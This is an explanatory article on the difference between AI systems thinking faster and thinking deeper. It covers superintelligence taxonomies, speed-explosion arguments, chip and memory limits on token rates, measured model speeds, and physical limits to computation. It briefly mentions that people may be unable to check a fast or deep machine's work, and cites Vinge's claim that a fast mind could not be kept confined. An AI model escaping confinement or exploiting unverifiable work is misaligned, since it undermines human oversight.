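# Fast and deep thought in machine intelligence, and what each means for people

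## What thinking faster and thinking deeper mean

A machine thinks faster than a person when it does thinking the person could also do in less time, and more deeply when it solves problems the person could not solve however long they had. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn this distinction since at least the early 1990s, mostly while arguing about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The distinction also matters outside that argument, because speed and depth make a machine's work hard to check for different reasons. A person may run out of time to check a fast machine's work even if they understand every step, whereas unlimited time may not be enough for them to understand a deep machine's work.

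Speed is how quickly a mind can do thinking that another mind could also do. The speed factor is how many times faster the mind is than a human doing the same thinking. Depth is how hard a problem a mind can solve when time is not the limit. Depth has no comparable unit, and it is unclear what "twice as deep" would mean.

A clerk who does a year's arithmetic in a day is about 365 times as fast as an ordinary colleague, and probably also faster at arithmetic than a mathematician who needs ten years to prove one theorem. But if the clerk has no idea how to find a proof and no way of learning, ten years of work would produce 3,650 years' worth of arithmetic and no theorem. Speeding the clerk up again would only produce more arithmetic. This example assumes that the clerk can never find a proof. People disagree about whether real minds have such limits, or whether a shallow mind could work its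 way to the proof given enough time.

Converting clock time to subjective time makes speed easier to picture. Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind does during an interval, and it equals clock time multiplied by the speed factor.

| Speed factor | One human minute holds | One human day holds | One human year holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2.7 years | 1,000 years |
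| 1,000,000 | about 1.9 years | about 2,700 years | 1 million years |

During a person's ten-minute coffee break, a mind with a speed factor of 1,000 has the equivalent of about a week to think. The table's figures hold only if everything the mind does speeds up equally. A real system could run at 1,000 on one kind of work and at 2 on another, and would then need a row for each.

### From two kinds of superhumanity to three forms of superintelligence

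In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) named the two advantages separately. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running faster, and introduced the term while arguing that people could not keep such a mind confined. "Strong superhumanity" meant something more than added speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, and conveyed it mostly by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever reach a human insight. He thought that much speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

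Five years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same distinction, calling the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. His example of the weak kind (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*) was an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running a thousand times faster than a biological one. It would perceive the world as slowed a thousandfold and could think a thousand times as many thoughts in the same time. He added that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

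Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has three forms in place of the two:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at tasks that break into parts, and one can improve it by adding intellects or by organising them better.
- A quality superintelligence, in the wording of Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry, is at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent".

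The collective form covers a system whose members are no faster and no deeper than people but exist in enormous numbers. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the ways of improving to a baker's options of baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. In another of the guide's examples, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The author infers that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at almost anything, since it never has to split the task or spend time communicating. The author considers a possible exception, which is that people in a group have different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another.

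Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in their "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is especially good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. For instance, a speed superintelligence could spend subjective centuries designing a deeper mind. The forms are therefore less separate in the long run than they first appear.

Depth is close to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, but the two are not the same. His term requires a minimum speed, so a machine that took four hundred years to find a proof no human could ever find would be deep but would not qualify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had earlier proposed a definition that did not involve speed. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he measured smartness by what a mind sees as obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend.

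### The argument for a speed explosion

Much of the interest in speed comes from an argument that it could feed on itself. Yudkowsky put it in a few lines in an essay of 1996. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes those lines as the most compelling case for a singularity, by which he means infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. Spelled out, the steps are:

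1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. People do the research behind each doubling, so a doubling costs two years of researchers' work.
3. Once AIs of human ability do the research, a doubling costs two years of their subjective time.
4. The AIs run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, then six weeks.

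The intervals form a geometric series, and although it has infinitely many terms its sum is finite:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 4 \text{ years}$$

After $n$ doublings, the speed factor is $2^n$ and $4(1 - 2^{-n})$ years have passed. Nearly all of the increase therefore happens shortly before the four-year mark. The tenth doubling brings the factor to 1,024 about a day and a half before that mark, and the twentieth brings it past a million two minutes before.

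The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes that only the researchers' thinking takes time, so factories and experiments keep pace, and that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead takes 50% more work than the one before, because the easy improvements go first, the intervals shrink by only a quarter each time and the total comes to eight years. If each takes twice the work of the last, every interval stays at two years and there is no explosion.

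It is also unclear how strong the loop is while humans are still in it. *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines Intel's engineers limited to computers no better than those of 1998, and argues that their progress would not fall to anything near its 1998 level. If so, the speed of the tools is a minor input when humans do the thinking, and the past record of chip design is weak evidence of what would happen once the designers themselves ran on the chips.

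In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed. He thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speeds far beyond the human level within a relatively short time, because human processing is probably far below the physical limit. He also notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

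Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's mathematics concerns something slightly different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let $c$ be the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial together, starting at 1. Spending at a rate $R$ adds artificial researchers, and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, so $dc/dt = Rx$. The community in turn makes computing cheaper: $d \ln x / dt = Ac$, where $A$ is set so that a community of size 1 doubles $x$ every four years. Together these give

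$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Because of the squared term, $c$ goes to infinity in finite time for any positive $R$. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity, and about 21 years if it would buy a hundredth.

These equations don't require any machine to think faster than the one before. The growth in the loop comes from increasing numbers of researchers and falling costs, and Chalmers suggests calling the growth in numbers a "population explosion". Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. In an afterthought, he wondered whether counting researchers was the right approach. He thought one machine with $n$ times the capacity should do much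 more than $n$ times the science, because its parts would communicate far better than separate people can.

### Speed without depth, and depth without speed

In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more capable one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Chalmers holds that the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are logically independent, meaning that either could happen without the other.

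If each generation of chips ran the same human-equivalent mind twice as fast, then after twenty doublings it would do about a million years of thinking in every calendar year, but with the same abilities it started with. Hutter gives the example of a world that contains only tic-tac-toe. The game has an optimal strategy that no player can improve on, so speed in that world could explode without any gain in intelligence.

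If only intelligence improves, each generation might take two years to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and no faster. If it makes sense to multiply intelligence at all, the machines reach ten times the original level after 25 generations, or fifty years, and their intelligence remains finite at every date. Chalmers adds that the two loops work especially well together. If two subjective years of work produce a machine that is both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, those 25 generations and all later ones fit within four calendar years.

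The independence of speed and intelligence explosions comes partly from Chalmers's assumption that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. Under that assumption, a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion is possible almost by definition. Hutter agrees that the two differ but finds the boundary hard to draw. If a mind and its surroundings speed up together, the mind notices no change. If only the mind speeds up, it can think for longer about each thing it observes, and its decisions should improve. Many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which return better answers the longer they run, so faster hardware makes them look smarter because they give better answers in the same amount of time.

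Removing the time limit often helps distinguish faster thinking from deeper thinking. A chess program given five minutes a move plays better on faster hardware, but it would play just as well on the old hardware with proportionally more time, so the upgrade has increased its speed without increasing its depth.

Computer chess offers some evidence about how much speed improves play in practice. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots computer chess ratings from the 1980s onward. Over those thirty-odd years, computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings rose in nearly a straight line. The post offers this as a reason to doubt that rapidly improving inputs produce rapidly improving intelligence. The evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the rating scale works. A 100-point lead means an expected score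 of 64% at any level of play. Each further 100 points therefore multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by the same amount, so when ratings rise in a straight line, those odds grow exponentially.

### Tokens, chains of thought and agents

Most of today's leading AI systems are built around language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often short words or parts of words. It typically produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so tokens per second is a natural first measure of its speed.

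A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Given 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. It can use the partial results it has written when generating later tokens. A longer chain uses more inference-time compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model on a problem rather than to train it.

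The same sum shows the difference between serial steps and parallel work. The two multiplications can run at the same time because neither needs the other's result. The addition is a serial step because it needs both products first. Extra processors speed up parallel work, but a chain of serial steps finishes sooner only if each step is made faster or the chain is made shorter. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted that speed as such has much to do with a program's intelligence, partly because enough parallelism can always make a program faster. That view is reasonable for his example, pattern recognition, which he thought depends on efficient retrieval from memory, but it fails for a long argument in which every line depends on the one before it.

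An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other computers or on the world. A programming agent, for instance, reads files, changes code, runs tests and tries again when they fail. Its developers can run many copies at once, and the copies can divide a job or each attempt all of it.

A system built from these parts combines speed, depth and number of copies. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. One copy working for ten hours writes 3.6 million tokens, and a hundred copies write as many in six minutes. The single copy can build one line of reasoning 3.6 million tokens long, while each of the hundred, working alone, stops at 36,000. A problem that needs a long serial argument may be solvable only by the single copy, but the hundred may suit a problem that needs one lucky idea.

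A finished result rarely shows whether a system thought faster, thought deeper, or ran many copies at once. If a system produces a new proof over a weekend, it may have done quickly what a good mathematician would have done in five years. It may have found a step that no mathematician would have found. Or a thousand copies may have tried a thousand routes while a checking program threw out the failures. Telling these apart takes three separate measurements. The first compares the system's speed with people's on problems that both can solve. The second gives a single copy more and more time until extra time stops helping. The third adds more copies while keeping the time for each fixed.

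## How fast machine thought runs and what limits it

A familiar argument for very fast machine minds compares the speeds of chips and neurons. A neuron fires up to about 100 times a second, while the clock of a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, roughly ten million times as fast. A mind that much faster than a person's would do about 19 years of human thinking every minute.

The ratio is roughly right for the parts, but a clock tick is much too short for a useful piece of thinking. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, added up the delays inside Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which is the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Reading from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Most of a language model's work consists of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of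 numbers. The A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest of these, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to keep the whole chip busy. A typical model in 2024 had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to follow one another, so one token took

$$200 \times 100 \text{ microseconds} = 20 \text{ milliseconds}$$

That is about 20 million ticks per token. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires twice in the same time.

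Erdil's calculation gives 50 tokens a second, and he concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But the calculation assumes that operators want to keep every chip busy. If each multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens a second, so an operator could run a model much faster by spreading it thinly over many chips and leaving most of their capacity unused, as several systems now do.

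Heat also limits speed. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and running the same chip faster produces more heat in the same space. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts, while a brain draws about 20 watts and, by the estimate Erdil uses, does about as much computation per second. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the designers of the Groq 3 LPX, a newer Nvidia system, spread heat more evenly across the chip. Nvidia says this change alone gave 10 to 11% more performance under the same thermal limit.

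### How a language model produces text

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the words are already there, so the chip can process them in parallel, and it keeps the results as a working memory of the conversation. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer token by token. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* explains that for each token the chip must fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Prefill therefore needs a lot of arithmetic, whereas during decode the chip mostly waits for data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Jalapeno Chip Is Outperforming Nvidia, AMD And Google Chips, SemiAnalysis Says* also draws this contrast.

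*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives a rough estimate of this limit. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and an A100 chip can read 2,039 billion bytes a second from memory. At one byte per weight, the chip could read all the weights about 12 times a second, enough to produce about 12 tokens.

A fetch takes the same time however many people the chip is serving, so operators group requests together. If a fetch takes 20 milliseconds, one user alone gets 50 tokens a second. When a hundred users share each fetch, the chip can produce up to 5,000 tokens a second at little extra cost, so each token is far cheaper. But every added user brings more arithmetic and another working memory for the chip to read, so each pass takes longer and everyone's answer slows down. Users get the highest speed when they have the hardware to themselves, but then they have to pay for all of it.

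Grouping requests also explains some very large numbers in the trade press. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports that AMD's newest chip produced 21,333 tokens a second when running the model DeepSeek-R1 in an offline test. That was the chip's total output over many simultaneous requests, and each chain of thought advanced far more slowly.

Steinhardt puts a formula to the trade between speed and total output. An operator can cut each matrix into tiles and give every tile to a different chip. One of GPT-3's main matrices measures 12,288 by 49,152, which makes 576 tiles of 1,024 by 1,024. Using 576 chips instead of the usual eight would ideally make the model 72 times faster, and he guesses about 30 times after overheads. In general, he estimates that the hardware for $k^3$ copies of a model can instead run one copy $k^2$ times faster. Total output then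 falls by a factor of $k$. With $k = 5$, the hardware for 125 copies at 5 times human speed would run one copy at 125 times human speed. (He later writes that a fifth as many copies could run at that speed, but by his own formula it should be a 125th as many.)

### Three ways to make one answer faster

The first way is to build chips that keep the weights closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. GPUs mostly hold the weights in separate memory beside the processor. The Groq 3 LPX keeps them in about 500 megabytes of memory on each chip, which is much faster to read but holds very little. A model with 31 billion weights needs about 62 chips, and one of the largest models would need thousands. Amazon's new system splits the work between an ordinary chip, which processes the prompt, and a chip with on-board memory, which generates the answer.

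Once the weights are that close, fetching them may no longer be the main delay. According to Tom's Hardware, a full rack of 256 Groq chips has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read a total of 40 million gigabytes a second. The rack could therefore read its entire memory about 312,000 times a second, some ninety times the token rate anyone outside Nvidia has measured on it. The remaining time is presumably spent on arithmetic and on passing results between chips, which takes 350 nanoseconds a hop. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a similar gap for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. In theory, 128 of these chips could read a model with a trillion weights more than 2,000 times a second, but real performance is far lower. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accordingly compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic.

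The second way is to use fewer weights. Steinhardt's tests on a family of open models suggested that making a model $k$ times larger slows it by about $k^{0.6}$, so a model a tenth of the size runs about four times faster. Smaller models are usually less capable, which can make their thinking shallower. Building a large model that uses only some of its weights for each token partly avoids this trade-off. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion at a time, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

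The third way is speculative decoding, or drafting ahead, and DeepSeek offers an optional module for it. A small model quickly drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If the small model drafts five tokens and the large one accepts four, one fetch of the weights has produced five tokens instead of one. This works best on predictable text, because a token that only the large model could have produced still takes a full pass.

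### Measured speeds in 2026

Published speeds for 2026 range from under 100 tokens a second to several thousand. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counts the tokens a user receives each second after the answer starts to arrive, which excludes the wait before the first token (*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*). MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranks 87 models using Artificial Analysis' data from June.

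| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 212 | Artificial Analysis, via MEO Advisors |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | Artificial Analysis, via MEO Advisors |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 358 | Artificial Analysis, via MEO Advisors |
| Inception's Mercury 2 | 1,075 | Artificial Analysis, via MEO Advisors |
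| Amazon's Ergo, ordinary Amazon chip | over 400 | Amazon, via Computertrends |
| Amazon's Ergo, with the on-board-memory chip | up to 2,200 | Amazon, via Computertrends |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B on the Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, via Tom's Hardware |

Nvidia (2026) announced the last figure as a record for that model. It came from a private system that handled one request at a time, while the next fastest, at 870 tokens a second, was a public service with many users. Nvidia also reported running the same model at 10,996 tokens a second, but that figure is the company's own. Gemma 4 31B is a small model, so Amazon's claim for Ergo, a programming model, is better evidence of how fast capable systems run, although it too comes from the seller. Amazon says that Ergo reaches 400 tokens a second on the ordinary chip and that models of similar ability usually run at less than half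 that speed.

### From tokens to a speed factor

A model's speed factor is its token rate divided by the human rate of thought. Steinhardt used a human rate of 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens a minute at four tokens to three words. By this measure, GPT-4, which generated 493 tokens a minute in April 2023, thought at almost exactly human speed. Gemini 3.5 Flash generates 222 tokens a second, or 13,320 a minute, which gives it a speed factor of about 26.

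Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was a factor of 5, and he gave even odds that it would fall between 0.5 and 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed the top of that range more than three years early, and the Groq record is about 410. He chose 5 because he expected higher speeds to bring little further practical benefit. That is reasonable if a person reads the output as it appears. Higher speeds are more useful for agents, which can write a great deal of text that nobody reads, over hundreds or thousands of steps, before they deliver anything. He was right that much higher speeds were technically possible. He also warned against picturing such a model as a sped-up human, since he expected a "sped-up worker" with an odd mix of skills.

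The figure of 380 words a minute is itself a choice. It describes condensed thought, in which people think in flashes of a few words. If they expand those flashes into full sentences, the same thinking comes to about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt took the lower number partly because it was close to the rates for reading and listening. Here is Gemini 3.5 Flash against several human yardsticks:

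| Human yardstick | Human rate | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled typing | 120 words a minute | 83 |
| Speaking | 160 words a minute | 62 |
| Reading | 300 words a minute | 33 |
| Condensed thought | 380 words a minute | 26 |
| Thought expanded into sentences | 4,200 words a minute | 2.4 |
| Computing capacity of the brain | 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second | 0.02 to 0.2 |

The last row uses Erdil's estimate that a brain does enough computation to run the language models of 2024 at those rates. By that standard, the machine is slower than a person. The conversion from tokens to words has a smaller effect. Steinhardt suspected that two tokens per word might be more realistic, which would cut the factor of 26 to about 18.

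Human speed can also be measured in bits a second, where a bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements and concludes that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist types ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English text is so predictable. A champion who memorises a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded takes in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 12 a second. Most of the paper's other measurements fall between 5 bits a second, for memorising binary digits, and about 50, for recognising objects.

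If a token is about four characters long, Gemini 3.5 Flash writes a little over 800 bits a second, or about 80 times the human rate of 10 bits a second. This roughly repeats the comparison in the typing row, because that human rate is the typist's. Gemini's rate is only about 18 to 30 times Zheng and Meister's range for reading English, which is 28 to 45 bits a second.

Their number measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second, not how fast the brain processes information, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. Hitting a key slightly harder when typing adds nothing, because the text stays the same. The brain handles far more information internally. Zheng and Meister put the flow from the senses at about a billion bits a second, and note that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's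 behaviour. Neurons are therefore a poor guide to the speed of a mind in people too. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

A fair comparison would also leave out the machine's internal processing. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, at 222 a second, to answer a yes-or-no question that takes a person an hour. Only the answer counts as output, so each produces one bit, the model in 23 seconds and the person in 3,600. The ratio of their information rates is about 160, which is just the ratio of their times, or the speed factor.

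Timing whole tasks also shows that a capable machine can be slow. A commenter on Erdil's post pointed out that chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could play at the level of the best humans, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think.

### Fast thought and many copies: the port of Bun

Accounts published in July 2026 describe how AI agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Bun's co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to turn 535,496 lines of Zig into over a million lines of Rust. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, he ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted routines that direct groups of agents, and the job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

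A year is about 33 times as long as 11 days, but that ratio doesn't measure the speed of any one copy of Claude. Part of it comes from longer working hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and 11 days around the clock are 264 hours, so the gain over the team in working time is only about 7.6 times.

Most of the rest comes from running many copies at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's description of the main translation, which ran for about two days in four groups of 16 copies. If the small team had four people, their year's work would total 8,000 hours. Sixty-four copies running for all 11 days would have worked about 17,000 hours, so each would have worked at about half a person's pace. But they probably did not all run throughout. If they ran only for the two days of translation and the 12 hours Sumner gives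 for fixing the compiler errors afterwards, each worked at about twice a person's pace.

These figures depend on Sumner's guess of a year and the assumed team of four, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of a few. Even so, they are far below the factor of 26 calculated from tokens per second for a single fast model. Some of the difference comes from checking, since agents reviewed each change two more times before it went in. Copies also spend time reading files and redoing work. At its peak the project produced about 1,300 lines a minute, or 20 per copy if all 64 were running, a rate no programmer could keep up for long. Over the two days of translation, each copy averaged about three lines of the original a minute.

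Copies of a model can translate separate files in parallel, but the work of making the files fit together is harder to divide. After the agents had translated everything, nothing compiled, and they had about 1,600 errors to fix, some of them caused by parts of the program that depended on one another in a circle. Sumner's time was also a limit. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, he says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their output for problems and having Claude adjust the routines.

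METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a well-known measure of AI progress called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the horizon does not measure the model's speed. A model with a horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes or in three days. Running it on a chip twice as fast would not change its horizon, unless the test had a time limit that the model had been missing. The horizon is closer to a measure of how hard a task a system can manage reliably, which makes it more relevant to depth than to speed.

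### What it costs to run a mind faster

Physics does not limit thought to human speed. The essayist Gwern makes this point about today's chips in *LLMs can be faster*. How much faster than people a machine can think depends largely on cost.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that, over a wide range of speeds, the cost of running a brain emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. A brain has many parts that work at once. A slow emulation can use a few processors, each simulating many neurons in turn. To double the speed, the operator doubles the number of processors and gives each half as many neurons. The emulation then costs twice as much per hour but does twice as much thinking, so a subjective year costs about the same at any speed in that range. The rule fails once the processors spend most of their time waiting for one another's signals.

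Speed costs more under Steinhardt's formula for language models than under Hanson's rule, which would let anyone in a hurry have the same thinking sooner at no extra charge. In Steinhardt's formula, running one copy $k^2$ times faster takes the hardware of $k^3$ copies, so the cost per hour rises as the speed to the power of 1.5. The cost per subjective year rises as the square root of the speed. At 100 times the speed, an hour costs 1,000 times as much and a subjective year costs ten times as much. The formula describes a particular way of dividing present models among present chips, so it is weaker evidence about machines designed for speed from the start.

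### Light delay and size

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a mind's speed limits its size and how far away it can hold a quick exchange. Take a person's reaction time as 0.1 seconds. A mind with a speed factor of 1,000 would react in 0.1 milliseconds, during which light covers 30 km. Because a signal has to go out and back, a partner must be within 15 km to answer within one reaction time. At a factor of a million, the partner must be within 15 metres. A signal to the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away over the surface, takes at least 0.13 seconds to go out and back, which is a day and a half of subjective time for the faster mind. Such delays would affect where fast emulations live and how they meet.

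The same limit applies inside a machine. Another commenter on Erdil's post proposed giving every connection in a brain-sized network its own circuit, which would make the machine about a million times faster than a brain. A reply estimated that a chip with $10^{15}$ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a clock shared by the whole chip could tick at most 300,000 times a second. At the proposal's figure of about 1,000 steps a second for the brain, the machine would be only about 300 times faster. The first commenter answered that real chips don't need a single shared clock, but distant parts still have to wait for each other's signals.

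Anders Sandberg's 1999 paper *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* examines computers as large as planets. Their main advantage is capacity, but signals take longer to cross a larger machine. Light takes almost half a second to cross a body as wide as Jupiter. If the parts of such a machine thought a million times faster than people, a message from one side to the other would take over five days of their subjective time. Each region of a very large mind could work very quickly, but the mind could act as a whole only slowly. Long chains of serial steps, which may be a source of depth, would run best in a small part of it.

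### The limits that energy sets

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast any computer could run if only the laws of physics held it back. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy $E$ needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and a logical operation requires such a change. The shortest possible operation takes

$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi \hbar}{2E}$$

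where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd applied this to one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass, and arrived at about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. An H100 does about $10^{15}$. Ordinary computers fall so far short mainly because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of particles to store each bit. Lloyd did not suggest that anyone would ever reach the limit.

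His result also covers the choice between one fast process and many slow ones. At this limit, dividing the energy among $N$ circuits makes each run at $1/N$ of the speed, but the total number of operations stays the same. A machine suits serial work better when it is compact and parallel work better when it is spread out.

A separate limit concerns heat. Rolf Landauer showed that some operations have an unavoidable energy cost, namely those that lose information, such as erasing a bit. The minimum at temperature $T$ is

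$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The H100 uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each arithmetic operation, more than 200 million times as much. An operation erases many bits, so the real margin is smaller, but there is still a great deal of room for machines that do more thinking with the same heat. A computer can in principle avoid the cost altogether if it performs only reversible operations, from whose results it could reconstruct the inputs. In practice it must still correct errors, and clearing away the errors means erasing bits.

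*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that a patient civilisation would save its energy for later, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. As the universe expands, it will cool for another 1.4 trillion years or so, from about 3 degrees above absolute zero today to a final temperature of about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ degrees. A joule could then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can today. The wait need not feel long, since minds running as software could slow down or stop until then. The paper offers this as a possible reason why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, which might be "aestivating", or sleeping through the heat.

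Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the argument assumes the disorder from erasing bits has to go into the background radiation of the universe. Today it can go elsewhere. If a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one, an ideal engine running between them can power the erasures and push the disorder into the cold object until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the objects were at the start, not on the temperature of the background radiation, so waiting gains nothing.

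Waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Both sides rely on simplified physics, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic account of the background radiation might undermine both the original argument and their reply. But they identify a specific mistaken assumption, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly. On present evidence, a civilisation would not get more thinking done by waiting. Bennett and colleagues also see a reason for it to act early, because matter left alone keeps losing usable order to its surroundings.

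## What makes reasoning deep

A mind can get further on a hard problem by chaining more steps while keeping track of them, or by taking better steps. Suppose someone saws two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. A solver who tries arrangements one by one would have to go through an enormous number before concluding that none works. A solver who thinks of the colours needs three steps. Every domino covers one black and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Therefore no arrangement can work.

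The quality of a reasoning step depends on the concepts a mind has, what it notices, and how early it abandons an unproductive line of reasoning. It also depends on reliability, which limits how long a chain of steps can usefully be. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and mistakes go uncorrected, a chain of 1,000 steps is right about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it is right about 90% of the time.

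### Why some work resists splitting

One person adding up 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions in a row. With 512 helpers, the job takes ten rounds. In the first round each helper adds one pair, which leaves 512 numbers. The next round leaves 256, and so on. This works because the grouping of the additions doesn't affect the total.

Now suppose the job is to start from a ten-digit number and follow 1,000 instructions, such as "square the number and keep the middle ten digits". A helper who wants to start at instruction 501 doesn't know what number the first 500 will produce, and would have to prepare answers for ten billion possible numbers to cover every case. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. More processors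 can therefore finish a pile of easy puzzles sooner, but not a single hard one, even when both take the same total work.

Computer scientists make this precise by imagining a circuit of simple operations that solves the problem. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path through it, which is also the time it would take with unlimited processors. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose size grows only polynomially with the input and whose depth grows only like a power of the input's logarithm. They call every other problem inherently serial. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that without the limit on size, a giant lookup table with the answer to every possible input would make any problem shallow.

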